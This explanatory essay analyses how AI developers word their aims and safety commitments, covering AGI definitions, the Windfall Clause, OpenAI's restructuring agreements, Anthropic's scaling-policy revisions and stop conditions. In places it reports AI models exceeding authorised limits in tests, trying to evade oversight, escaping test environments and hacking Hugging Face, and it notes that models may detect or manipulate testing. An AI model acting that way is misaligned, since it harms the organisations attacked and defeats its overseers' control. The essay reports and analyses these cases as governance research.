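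The panel in the Microsoft agreement improved on leaving the decision to OpenAI, but it could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. It could reject an early declaration, which was Microsoft's main worry, but could do nothing about a late one. The public might worry about a late declaration instead, because a company whose duties begin when it reaches AGI can postpone them by not declaring it. Aguilera Briones proposes checking who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies and verifies it, and who can revise it. A drafter should also check who can start the process.

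The three methods work better together. For example, a company could write:

"AGI means an AI system that does at least as well as the median professional in 80% of the desk jobs on the attached list. National science academies will choose a panel of five people to decide whether we have built one. The panel must begin its review within 30 days of any of our models passing the attached test, or whenever two of its members ask."

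The test only starts the process here, so it does little harm if it turns out to be too easy. People would still argue about what "as well as" means, but the panel's job is to settle those arguments.

Sometimes it is better not to use the term "AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen. A company worried about that ability should name it directly, because a model might be able to design a pathogen while still falling short of AGI, for example because it can't remember yesterday's conversation.

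### What the aim covers

A company can define all its terms well and still leave out what readers care about most, so a drafter should check which legal entities, AI systems, activities and harms the statement covers, and for what period.

**Legal entities.** The Charter makes its promises in the name of "OpenAI" and "we", but OpenAI now includes a non-profit foundation and a public benefit corporation, and the Charter doesn't specify which of them is bound. The gap is larger outside the group, because the October 2025 agreement with Microsoft allows for Microsoft using OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI itself. That system could depend heavily on OpenAI's work without being covered by the Charter's promises. A statement of aims could list the companies it binds and include a promise to put the same conditions in any licence.

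**Systems.** A company's most capable model may be one it has not released. Thieves could still steal it, and staff could use it to help build its successor. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, partly deals with this. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that its regular risk reports cover "all publicly deployed models", as well as internal models that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Williams and Freund welcome the inclusion of internal models. A stricter rule would not leave the choice of internal models to the company, but would cover every one that outperforms its best public model on a named set of tests.

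**Activities.** Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed this language. The word "train" mattered because a promise that covers only deployment lets a company build a dangerous model and keep it. A statement of aims should also define "deploy", since some readers will assume it includes use by the company's own staff and others won't.

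A statement of aims should address the release of model weights separately, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI may release open-weight models that meet "requisite capability criteria". OpenAI's announcement does not include the criteria, so outsiders can't tell which models qualify.

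**Harms.** Version 3.0 added sabotage by AI models to Anthropic's list of catastrophic risks. It removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations, which had only been a capability under assessment, never a full category. Anthropic gave no reason for the removals, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That may be right, but Live Science reports that by September frontier models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. A developer that drops a harm should explain why and say whether another of its policies covers it, so that readers can tell whether it has solved the problem, moved it to another policy or stopped working on it.

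**Period.** In the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, "whichever is first". Combining an event with a date is useful when nobody knows whether the event will happen. Choosing the earlier of the two suits a right that one party wants to end, but a safety duty should usually last until the later. Otherwise, it could lapse in 2030 even if AGI were a month away, or on the day AGI arrived, when people might need it most.

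### "Safe" and "benefit"

Better definitions help less with "safe" and "benefit", because people disagree about how much risk to accept and what makes a life better. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels", which left it unclear what was acceptable. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, argued at an event that defining acceptable risk requires democratic input, according to OpenAI's summary.

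A company can still set minimum conditions and say openly what those conditions leave undecided. For example, it might call a model safe only if the model never exceeds its authorised limits in the company's security evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed this condition because it exceeded its limits in almost half of the test cases. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its limits, but The Next Web reports that Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight, so a model that meets this condition could still be dangerous.

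The company should therefore avoid introducing such a list with "safe means". It would be more honest to write, "We will not release a model that fails any of these conditions. A model that passes may still be dangerous, and our board will publish its reasons for accepting the remaining risk." Readers can check the first sentence against test results, and they can check that the board has published its reasons, even if they think the reasons are bad.

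"Benefit" can work the same way if the company says what it is comparing with what. Suppose a company says its AI tutor benefits schoolchildren. It could require, as a minimum, that pupils who use the tutor for a year learn at least as much mathematics as similar pupils who don't. A trial could test that, but it couldn't settle whether a small gain in mathematics is worth an hour less each day with a human teacher. Parents who accept all the results will still disagree about this, so the company should say who will make that judgement, and it should publish their reasons along with the scores.

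## Saying who should benefit and whose interest gives way

When a company sells an AI tutor to schools, the pupils are its beneficiaries, the people it says it wants to help. Their teachers are stakeholders because the tutor could change or end their jobs, but the company hasn't promised to benefit them. The directors decide whether to sell it. A statement of aims should distinguish these roles. Otherwise, teachers might read a promise to "consult stakeholders" as a promise that they will benefit, and pupils might assume they have a say when they don't.

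OpenAI's mission makes everyone a beneficiary. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general, elected only by that state's voters, represents the beneficiaries of non-profits. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but being a beneficiary doesn't protect anyone from harm. Humanity includes the staff of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's AI agents hacked into in July 2026 after escaping from a test. It also includes OpenAI's investors, so OpenAI could count their profits as progress on its mission.

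### Four readings of "benefits all of humanity"

The phrase could mean that humanity's total wellbeing rises, that every person is better off, that most people are better off, or that the worst-off are better off. To see how these readings disagree, suppose that humanity consists of five people and that a company has four ways to release a new AI system. The table gives annual incomes in thousands of dollars. (Income leaves out health and freedom, among other things, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.)

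| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eve | Total | Readings satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 | 200 | |
| Plan 1 | 8 | 18 | 28 | 38 | 300 | 392 | Larger total |
| Plan 2 | 5 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 80 | 190 | Most people better off |
| Plan 3 | 15 | 19 | 28 | 38 | 90 | 190 | Worst-off better off |
| Plan 4 | 11 | 21 | 31 | 41 | 101 | 205 | All four |

Plan 4 satisfies every reading, but it makes each person only $1,000 richer. A company that wanted the largest total would choose Plan 1, which makes four of the five people poorer. One that wanted to do as much as possible for the worst-off would choose Plan 3.

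Each reading permits something that many people would object to. Under "most people", a majority can gain while Ana loses half her income. The "worst-off" reading allows any loss to the other four as long as nobody ends up with less than Ana has now. "Worst-off" could also mean either the person who is poorest today or whoever is poorest afterwards. If Plan 3 cut Ben's income to 9, Ana would be better off, but the poorest person would have less than before.

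A company that aims to benefit every person, as Google DeepMind's "benefits everyone" suggests, falls short if even one person loses out. In practice a company would have to use a looser reading, and it should say which one. It could also combine two readings, for example by requiring that average income rises and that the poorest tenth of people lose nothing.

Sharing can remove some of the conflict. If Eve gave $10,000 to each of the others under Plan 1, the five incomes would be $18,000, $28,000, $38,000, $48,000 and $260,000. Everyone would be better off than without the release, and the poorest person would have more than under Plan 3. But this works only if Eve gives the money. The owners of a very successful AI company would be in her position, so a promise made in advance about how much they will give away makes "all of humanity" much more believable.

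### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes what such a promise might look like. A company that signed would be legally bound to donate part of its profits if they ever reached around 1% of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year). Separate organisations, called distributors, would receive the money and spend it for the common good.

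The formula works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. The paper offers this schedule as an illustration:

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of this slice that the company donates |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

In the paper's main example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

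- The first 0.1% of world product is $268 billion, and the company owes nothing on it.
- The next slice, up to 1%, is $2.412 trillion. At 1%, the company owes $24.12 billion.
- The remaining $2.32 trillion falls in the 20% band, so the company owes $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of the profit. An accountant could check it using the company's accounts and a published estimate of gross world product, so this promise is far easier to check than a mission to benefit humanity.

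But the formula doesn't settle who receives the money. Split equally, $488 billion would give ten billion people about $49 each, or the poorest 500 million about $976 each. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether countries should get equal shares, whether the money should follow population, and whether poorer states should come first, but leave these questions open. They would be easier to answer for someone who had already decided how to read "all of humanity".

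A company might sign because the promise costs little as long as such profits are unlikely. In an earlier, shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1% chance of reaching these profits by 2060 and then owing $488 billion a year for ever. They put the expected cost, discounted to 2019, at about $649 million, although their stated discount rate of 10% gives nearer $1 billion. A large company could afford either sum. Gilead Sciences, the biggest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million that year.

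This also means companies have more reason to refuse as the profits become more likely, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive.

Critics ask why governments shouldn't just tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and that states may be better at collecting them. They reply that a government spends its taxes mostly on its own citizens, while a company can promise to pay people anywhere. This seems a good reply for a company that claims to serve all of humanity. It also doesn't rule out taxes, and they suggest that a well-designed global tax should replace the Clause.

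Evasion is a more serious worry. A company could move its profits to a subsidiary, but a contract can prevent that by counting the whole group's profits. A company rich enough to defeat or intimidate the courts is much harder to deal with. The paper suggests some precautions, such as giving the distributors shares in the company, but it concedes that the rule of law depends on much more than one contract.

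Investors might also prefer companies that haven't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the donation in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on the profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Mueller and Harack, 2021) models competing developers and finds that they rarely want to withdraw their support for the clause, even after learning one another's capabilities.

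*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the Clause would mainly benefit managers. It could give them more reason to race, because they would have more power over the money than under ordinary corporate governance. How far this is true depends on who controls the distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues want it to be accountable, but also suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign. The Clause shares money but doesn't change who controls the technology, as the paper acknowledges.

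### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

OpenAI once made a somewhat similar promise. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and gave its non-profit the right to everything above the caps. OpenAI abolished the caps when it restructured in October 2025.

Sam Altman justified removing the caps by saying they made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. This argument is weak, because if many companies shared the profits, OpenAI would be less likely to reach the caps and they would cost its investors little. Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter about AI and capitalism, suggests that investors cared because they had begun to see a real chance of reaching the caps. If so, these investors were less patient than the companies in Bova and colleagues' model.

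The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the new company in place of its right to profits above the caps. The stake was then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

In the $5 trillion example, a 26% stake like the Foundation's would yield $1.3 trillion if the company paid out all its profit, compared with $488 billion under the Windfall Clause's illustrative schedule. The stake also has value at ordinary levels of profit, when a company that had signed the Clause would owe nothing. But it is probably worth much less than what the Foundation would have received under the old caps if OpenAI had become extremely rich.

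The stake doesn't oblige the Foundation to spend anything, however. According to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation had about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02% of its assets. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation began the year with only $14 million and received its shares in October.

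In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. $1 billion is 0.6% of $167 billion. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion, but the Foundation is not legally a private foundation. It has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", or preparing society for the problems that AI brings. Taylor gave no date for meeting this commitment, which would take until about 2051 at $1 billion a year.

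The shares have probably become much more valuable since the filing. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports a November valuation at which a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, though new share issues may have reduced that stake. A pledge written as a percentage of assets would adjust to such changes. It could read, "Each year the Foundation will spend at least 5% of its assets, and at least half of that in countries with below-average incomes."

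Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that a coalition of critics wants the Foundation to diversify. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor presented this dependence as an advantage, since OpenAI's success would pay for more philanthropy. But the Foundation is also supposed to stop OpenAI from releasing dangerous models, and it has a reason to hesitate because it gains from the company's growth.

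### Three ways to order conflicting aims

A statement of aims can specify what a company will do when two of its aims conflict. Suppose the company is choosing a release date for a model and scores each possible date from 0 to 100 on safety and on benefit to users.

| Release date | Safety | Benefit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| In six weeks | 75 | 68 | 143 |
| In a year | 80 | 20 | 100 |

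- **Strict priority.** The company compares safety first and considers benefit only to break a tie. It releases the model in a year.
- **Weights.** The company multiplies each score by the importance of that aim and adds the results. With equal weights, it releases the model now. If safety counts double, it waits six weeks.
- **Minimum levels.** The company requires at least 70 for safety and 40 for benefit. Only the six-week delay qualifies.

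Strict priority is the easiest of these methods to state, but in this case it gives up 48 points of benefit for five points of safety. Weights avoid that, but they let a large enough benefit justify almost any danger. Minimum levels limit what the company may sacrifice, but they don't settle what to do if several options qualify, or none do. A developer could combine the methods: "We will not release a model that falls below our safety minimum, whatever its benefits. Among releases that meet it, we will choose the one that helps the most people."

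Delaware law gives directors of public benefit corporations, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, much less guidance. They have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. This resembles weighting, but the law doesn't specify how much each interest should count.

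### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

For some of OpenAI's decisions, the attorneys general of California and Delaware replaced the balancing of interests with a strict order of priority. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control of the business, but it dropped that plan under pressure from both officials. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan.

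The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the for-profit company's directors to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests. The table sets out the agreement's terms.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Control | While it keeps its special "Class N" shares, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its main assets, create most kinds of new voting shares, issue more Class N shares, or weaken the rights attached to them. |
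| Mission and Charter | The company has the same mission as the Foundation. It publishes the OpenAI Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out the mission. |
| Directors' duties | Foundation directors must further the mission and owe duties to its public beneficiaries. Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security. |
| Safety and Security Committee | The committee belongs to the Foundation. It oversees safety in developing and deploying models, and has an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. |
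| The committee's chair | The chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The chair can observe all meetings of the company's board and receives the same information as its members. |
| Boards | Within a year, a second director serves only on the Foundation's board. Most company directors are independent, in the judgement of the company's board. Only independent directors sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees. People on both boards have annual training in their duties. |
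| Support | The company gives the Foundation reasonable access to research, technology and staff free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation decides. |
| Young people | OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others. |
| Reports and meetings | The company reports publicly on its progress at least once a year. Members of the Foundation's mission committee are available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter or more often. OpenAI helps set the agenda and provides timely information. |
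| Notice | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a material loss of its special rights, or a headquarters move out of California. It pays for experts to help the attorney general review these changes. It also gives notice of material changes to the committee's authority. |
| Location | Both organisations keep their headquarters in California, subject to the directors' legal duties. |
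| Disputes | A San Francisco court resolves them. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. |

Delaware secured most of the same terms. Its summary is firmer on the Charter, referring to the company "using the principles", while California's text refers to it publishing a document that describes them. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics' group Not For Private Gain, welcomed the Charter's inclusion but pointed out that the Charter is not in the company's certificate of incorporation. The critics think it would have to be there to bind the company legally, including to its promise to assist a rival close to AGI.

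The mission-only rule is the strongest part of the agreements, but its scope is unclear. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI's articles don't define "safety and security decisions". A decision to release a model that can hack into banks is surely one. A decision to move 50 engineers from safety testing to a new product is harder to classify, and directors may consider profit only if they conclude that it isn't a safety and security decision. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could also conflict with its mission.

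The rule also excludes only some of the interests that can conflict. Suppose a new model would help millions of patients but make cyberattacks easier. Directors can't consider the model's revenue, but they still have to weigh the patients against the victims of attacks, and both groups are part of humanity. They would have to decide what "benefits all of humanity" means, which neither attorney general asked them to do. A director could even justify considering profit by arguing that OpenAI needs money to fulfil its mission.

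Most of the people applying the rule sit on two boards with different duties. The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was joining its board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts Christiano and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who don't also sit on the company's board. This meets the agreement's requirement. The other nine must disregard shareholders' interests when they discuss safety but may consider them when they discuss prices.

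California already considers the safeguards insufficient. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state sued in November over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the company, and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, the safety committee could not have stopped the attack while it was happening, however broad its powers.

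### How the affected public gets a say

Humanity's main influence over OpenAI has so far come through these two elected officials. Former employees and other campaigners wrote open letters urging them to act, and the final structure was much closer to what the campaigners wanted than OpenAI's first plan had been. The Foundation kept control of board appointments and gained a larger stake than the press had reported earlier in the year, but the campaigners failed to save the profit caps. The letters' effect is hard to separate from that of the officials' own reviews. People outside the United States, who make up about 96% of OpenAI's beneficiaries, could not vote for either official.

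In its "Democratization" principle, OpenAI promises something more direct but does not name the decisions or processes involved. Developers have asked the public about narrower matters. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model to follow them. Anthropic later added one of the resulting principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries about how its models should behave and changed some of its published rules in response. But in both cases the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, and neither exercise let participants decide whether to train or release a more powerful model.

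OpenAI also set up a $50 million fund for non-profits and community organisations on the recommendation of its Nonprofit Commission, an outside advisory group. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing profits as one meaning of "democratising" AI, but people who receive a grant don't gain any control over the technology. For the Windfall Clause, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting the public elect some of the people who distribute the money, or letting individuals challenge its management in court. Either would give people power over the spending, which OpenAI's grant recipients don't have.

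A developer that wants to promise the public a say should specify the decision, who will take part, and what happens if they disagree with the company. It might write: "Before we release a model that our tests rate as high-risk, an independent body will choose 300 adults at random from at least 30 countries. They will hear from our staff and our critics. If most of them oppose the release, we will delay it for 60 days and publish a reply to their reasons." The company could still release the model after the delay. To give the public a veto, it would have to require the panel's consent, and then decide whether 300 people should be able to keep a system that is useful for designing medicines from everyone else.

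## Setting constraints and stop conditions

If a panel of 300 adults votes to delay a high-risk model for 60 days, the company still needs to know which activities to stop. Otherwise, it could hold back the public release while its engineers use the model every day to build a stronger one.

A stop condition is a constraint that requires the developer to halt or delay a stated activity after a stated event. Most constraints apply all the time, like a rule against helping anyone make a biological weapon, but a stop condition does not restrict the developer until the event happens. A company can therefore easily announce one years before it would have to act on it, then be tempted to reinterpret the promise when the event is close.

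### The parts of a stop condition

A complete stop condition names the event, whoever determines that it has happened, the activity that stops, the evidence needed to resume, and any exceptions. A company might write:

"If one of our models takes control of a computer outside its test network, the laboratory that runs our security tests will publish the fact within two days. We will then stop training the model and stop all use of it, except by staff finding out how it escaped. We will resume when the laboratory has run the test 500 times without an escape."

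The event that triggers a stop should be something people can recognise before it does serious harm. An escape usually leaves records, but dangerous knowledge of biology is much harder to recognise. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy in February, it reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the evidence remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Given this uncertainty, it added the stricter safeguards. A drafter can take the same approach by making the stop apply unless tests show that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

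In the example, the laboratory decides whether the event has happened, because the company would lose money by admitting it. This only partly solves the problem, since the company pays the laboratory and could hire a more lenient one next year.

Companies often announce a length for a pause, such as 60 days, instead of a test for ending it, so the pause can end before anyone has fixed the fault. The example requires 500 clean runs, meaning runs without an escape. If the model escaped in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no escapes in 500 independent runs would be (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.006. So 500 clean runs are good evidence that the model escapes less than 0.6% of the time. If the company ran the model a million times a day, there could still be almost 6,000 escapes a day, so it should probably require many more clean runs. The runs are also weak evidence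 if the model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

The exception is necessary because without it nobody could study the escape. But it should stay narrow. If it allowed "essential research", managers could call almost anything essential.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

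OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an unusually generous stop condition. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

This trigger is less precise than it looks, because nobody can observe the probability it depends on. One forecaster might put a rival's chance at 45% and another at 55%, and no later event would show which was right. The meaning of "success" is also unclear when there are several rivals. Suppose five companies each have an 18% chance of being the first to build AGI within two years. AGI is then 90% likely, but no company has a better-than-even chance of being first, so the promise doesn't apply. If "success" means building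 AGI at all, several companies could pass 50% at the same time, and OpenAI would have to choose which one to help.

The Charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and it doesn't name anyone to judge whether a rival qualifies. OpenAI may not have the information to judge this itself. In November 2026 it said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). "Stop competing" could mean closing ChatGPT or just ending one research project. The Charter also doesn't specify what OpenAI would do if the rival became reckless after OpenAI had started helping it.

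The clause's current status is doubtful, partly because OpenAI left the Charter out of its certificate of incorporation. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI now says it supports a competitive ecosystem and not a race with a single winner, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop competing. Greg Brockman has also suggested that people might come to see GPT-6 Astra as the arrival of AGI. If they do, no rival can reach AGI first, and the promise will have lapsed without ever applying. OpenAI could clear up much of this doubt by announcing whether it still considers itself bound.

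### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, paired levels of AI capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. If the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment until the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic's policy was close to a complete stop condition, but the company judged for itself whether a model had reached a level. It also left the safeguards for the higher levels largely undefined, planning to define them as it learned more. The policy therefore lacked the most important evidence requirements, those for resuming with the most powerful models.

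The exception was another weakness, and Williams and Freund trace how it broadened. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to make a case to the US government for regulation. Since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, at least one of them could easily have met this condition at any time.

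The exception was in a footnote, and many readers still thought the pause was binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pause. It also separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic remained committed to its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but moved stronger security, intended to stop government hackers from stealing model weights, to the industry recommendations.

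Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gave a collective action problem as the main reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

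Whether a careful developer makes the world safer by stopping depends on how much its presence lowers the risk its rivals add. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and each of two rivals adds 3, for a total of 7. If the developer stops and the rivals still add 3 each, the total falls to 6. But if its research and example had been keeping the rivals careful, and each would add 4 without it, the total rises to 8. In this example, stopping makes the world safer only if the developer's presence lowers each rival's risk by less than half a point.

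Nobody can measure that influence directly, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to overestimate it. It could even have the opposite effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead also "accelerates the field".

Anthropic's second reason was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause. This problem is real, but it is at least as good an argument for letting someone else make the declaration. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic thinks broad outside review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. They reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations, for example by committing to work with them.

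Anthropic also feared that it might be unable to end a pause on its own. It cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that meeting the highest of RAND's security standards was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had expected governments to become more willing to act as AI grew more capable, but it said they had moved slowly.

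Williams and Freund think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious, and it might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. Under the new policy, Anthropic can publicly report that a model's risk is unacceptably high and release it anyway, which would get much less attention than a pause would. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic's example.

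On balance, though, they prefer the new policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company won't fulfil. That is a fair defence of removing the old promise, but Anthropic could have replaced it with a smaller one. For example, it could have promised to stop training for 30 days after a model reached a threshold while outside experts examined the evidence. This would have been far less of a burden than an open-ended pause, and nine months later Anthropic chose to delay training for longer than that.

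Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. The latest version appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and keeps the split between company plans and industry recommendations. It defines one threshold much more carefully than Version 3.0 did. The threshold concerns AI that automates AI research, and a model can meet it in two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
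- Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a normal year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years' growth into one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold. The word "expect" is also useful because it lets the threshold apply before the acceleration has happened.

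In an amended prospectus on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Under its plan for the threshold, the company must pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish risk reports with outside review. These measures could all be valuable, but none requires Anthropic to stop anything.

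### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first one on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

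The post commits OpenAI to very little. In its strongest sentence, OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. OpenAI says every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. But a company could break it only by knowingly building a system that people couldn't control. If the company wrongly believed it would stay in control, it could lose control without breaking the commitment.

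OpenAI has also decided to publish its perplexity scores over time. Outsiders can check whether it does, but publishing a score doesn't limit anything.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. The post also gives no date by which OpenAI would adopt its own limit if the other labs refused. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished policy. But OpenAI could have committed to supplying the details, for example by writing, "By 31 March 2027 we will publish the capability score at which we will stop training. We will also name an outside body that must confirm that people can monitor our models before we go past it."

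The phrase "relative to people" should also specify whether those people have access to AI. A chemist with an AI assistant can do much more than a chemist without one. If OpenAI counts what people can do with AI, each stronger model could raise human capabilities and so raise the limit on the next model. A limit based on what people can do unaided would rise far more slowly.

OpenAI has shown that it can stop without a written rule. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, Constantin reports, and OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Outsiders still can't predict what would make it stop again. Early that month Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but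 he also asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

In an essay published the same day as OpenAI's post, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he explains that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (making a model's aims match its developers' intentions) and that no incident had prompted the delay.

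This is much more definite than OpenAI's post, because it names an activity and two months. Anthropic will also extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But the delay is still a single decision and gives no rule for the model after next.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent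 the time on later stages anyway. Anthropic could answer such doubts by giving its planned dates in advance to METR, the non-profit that already assesses its models and safety practices, so that METR could confirm any later change.

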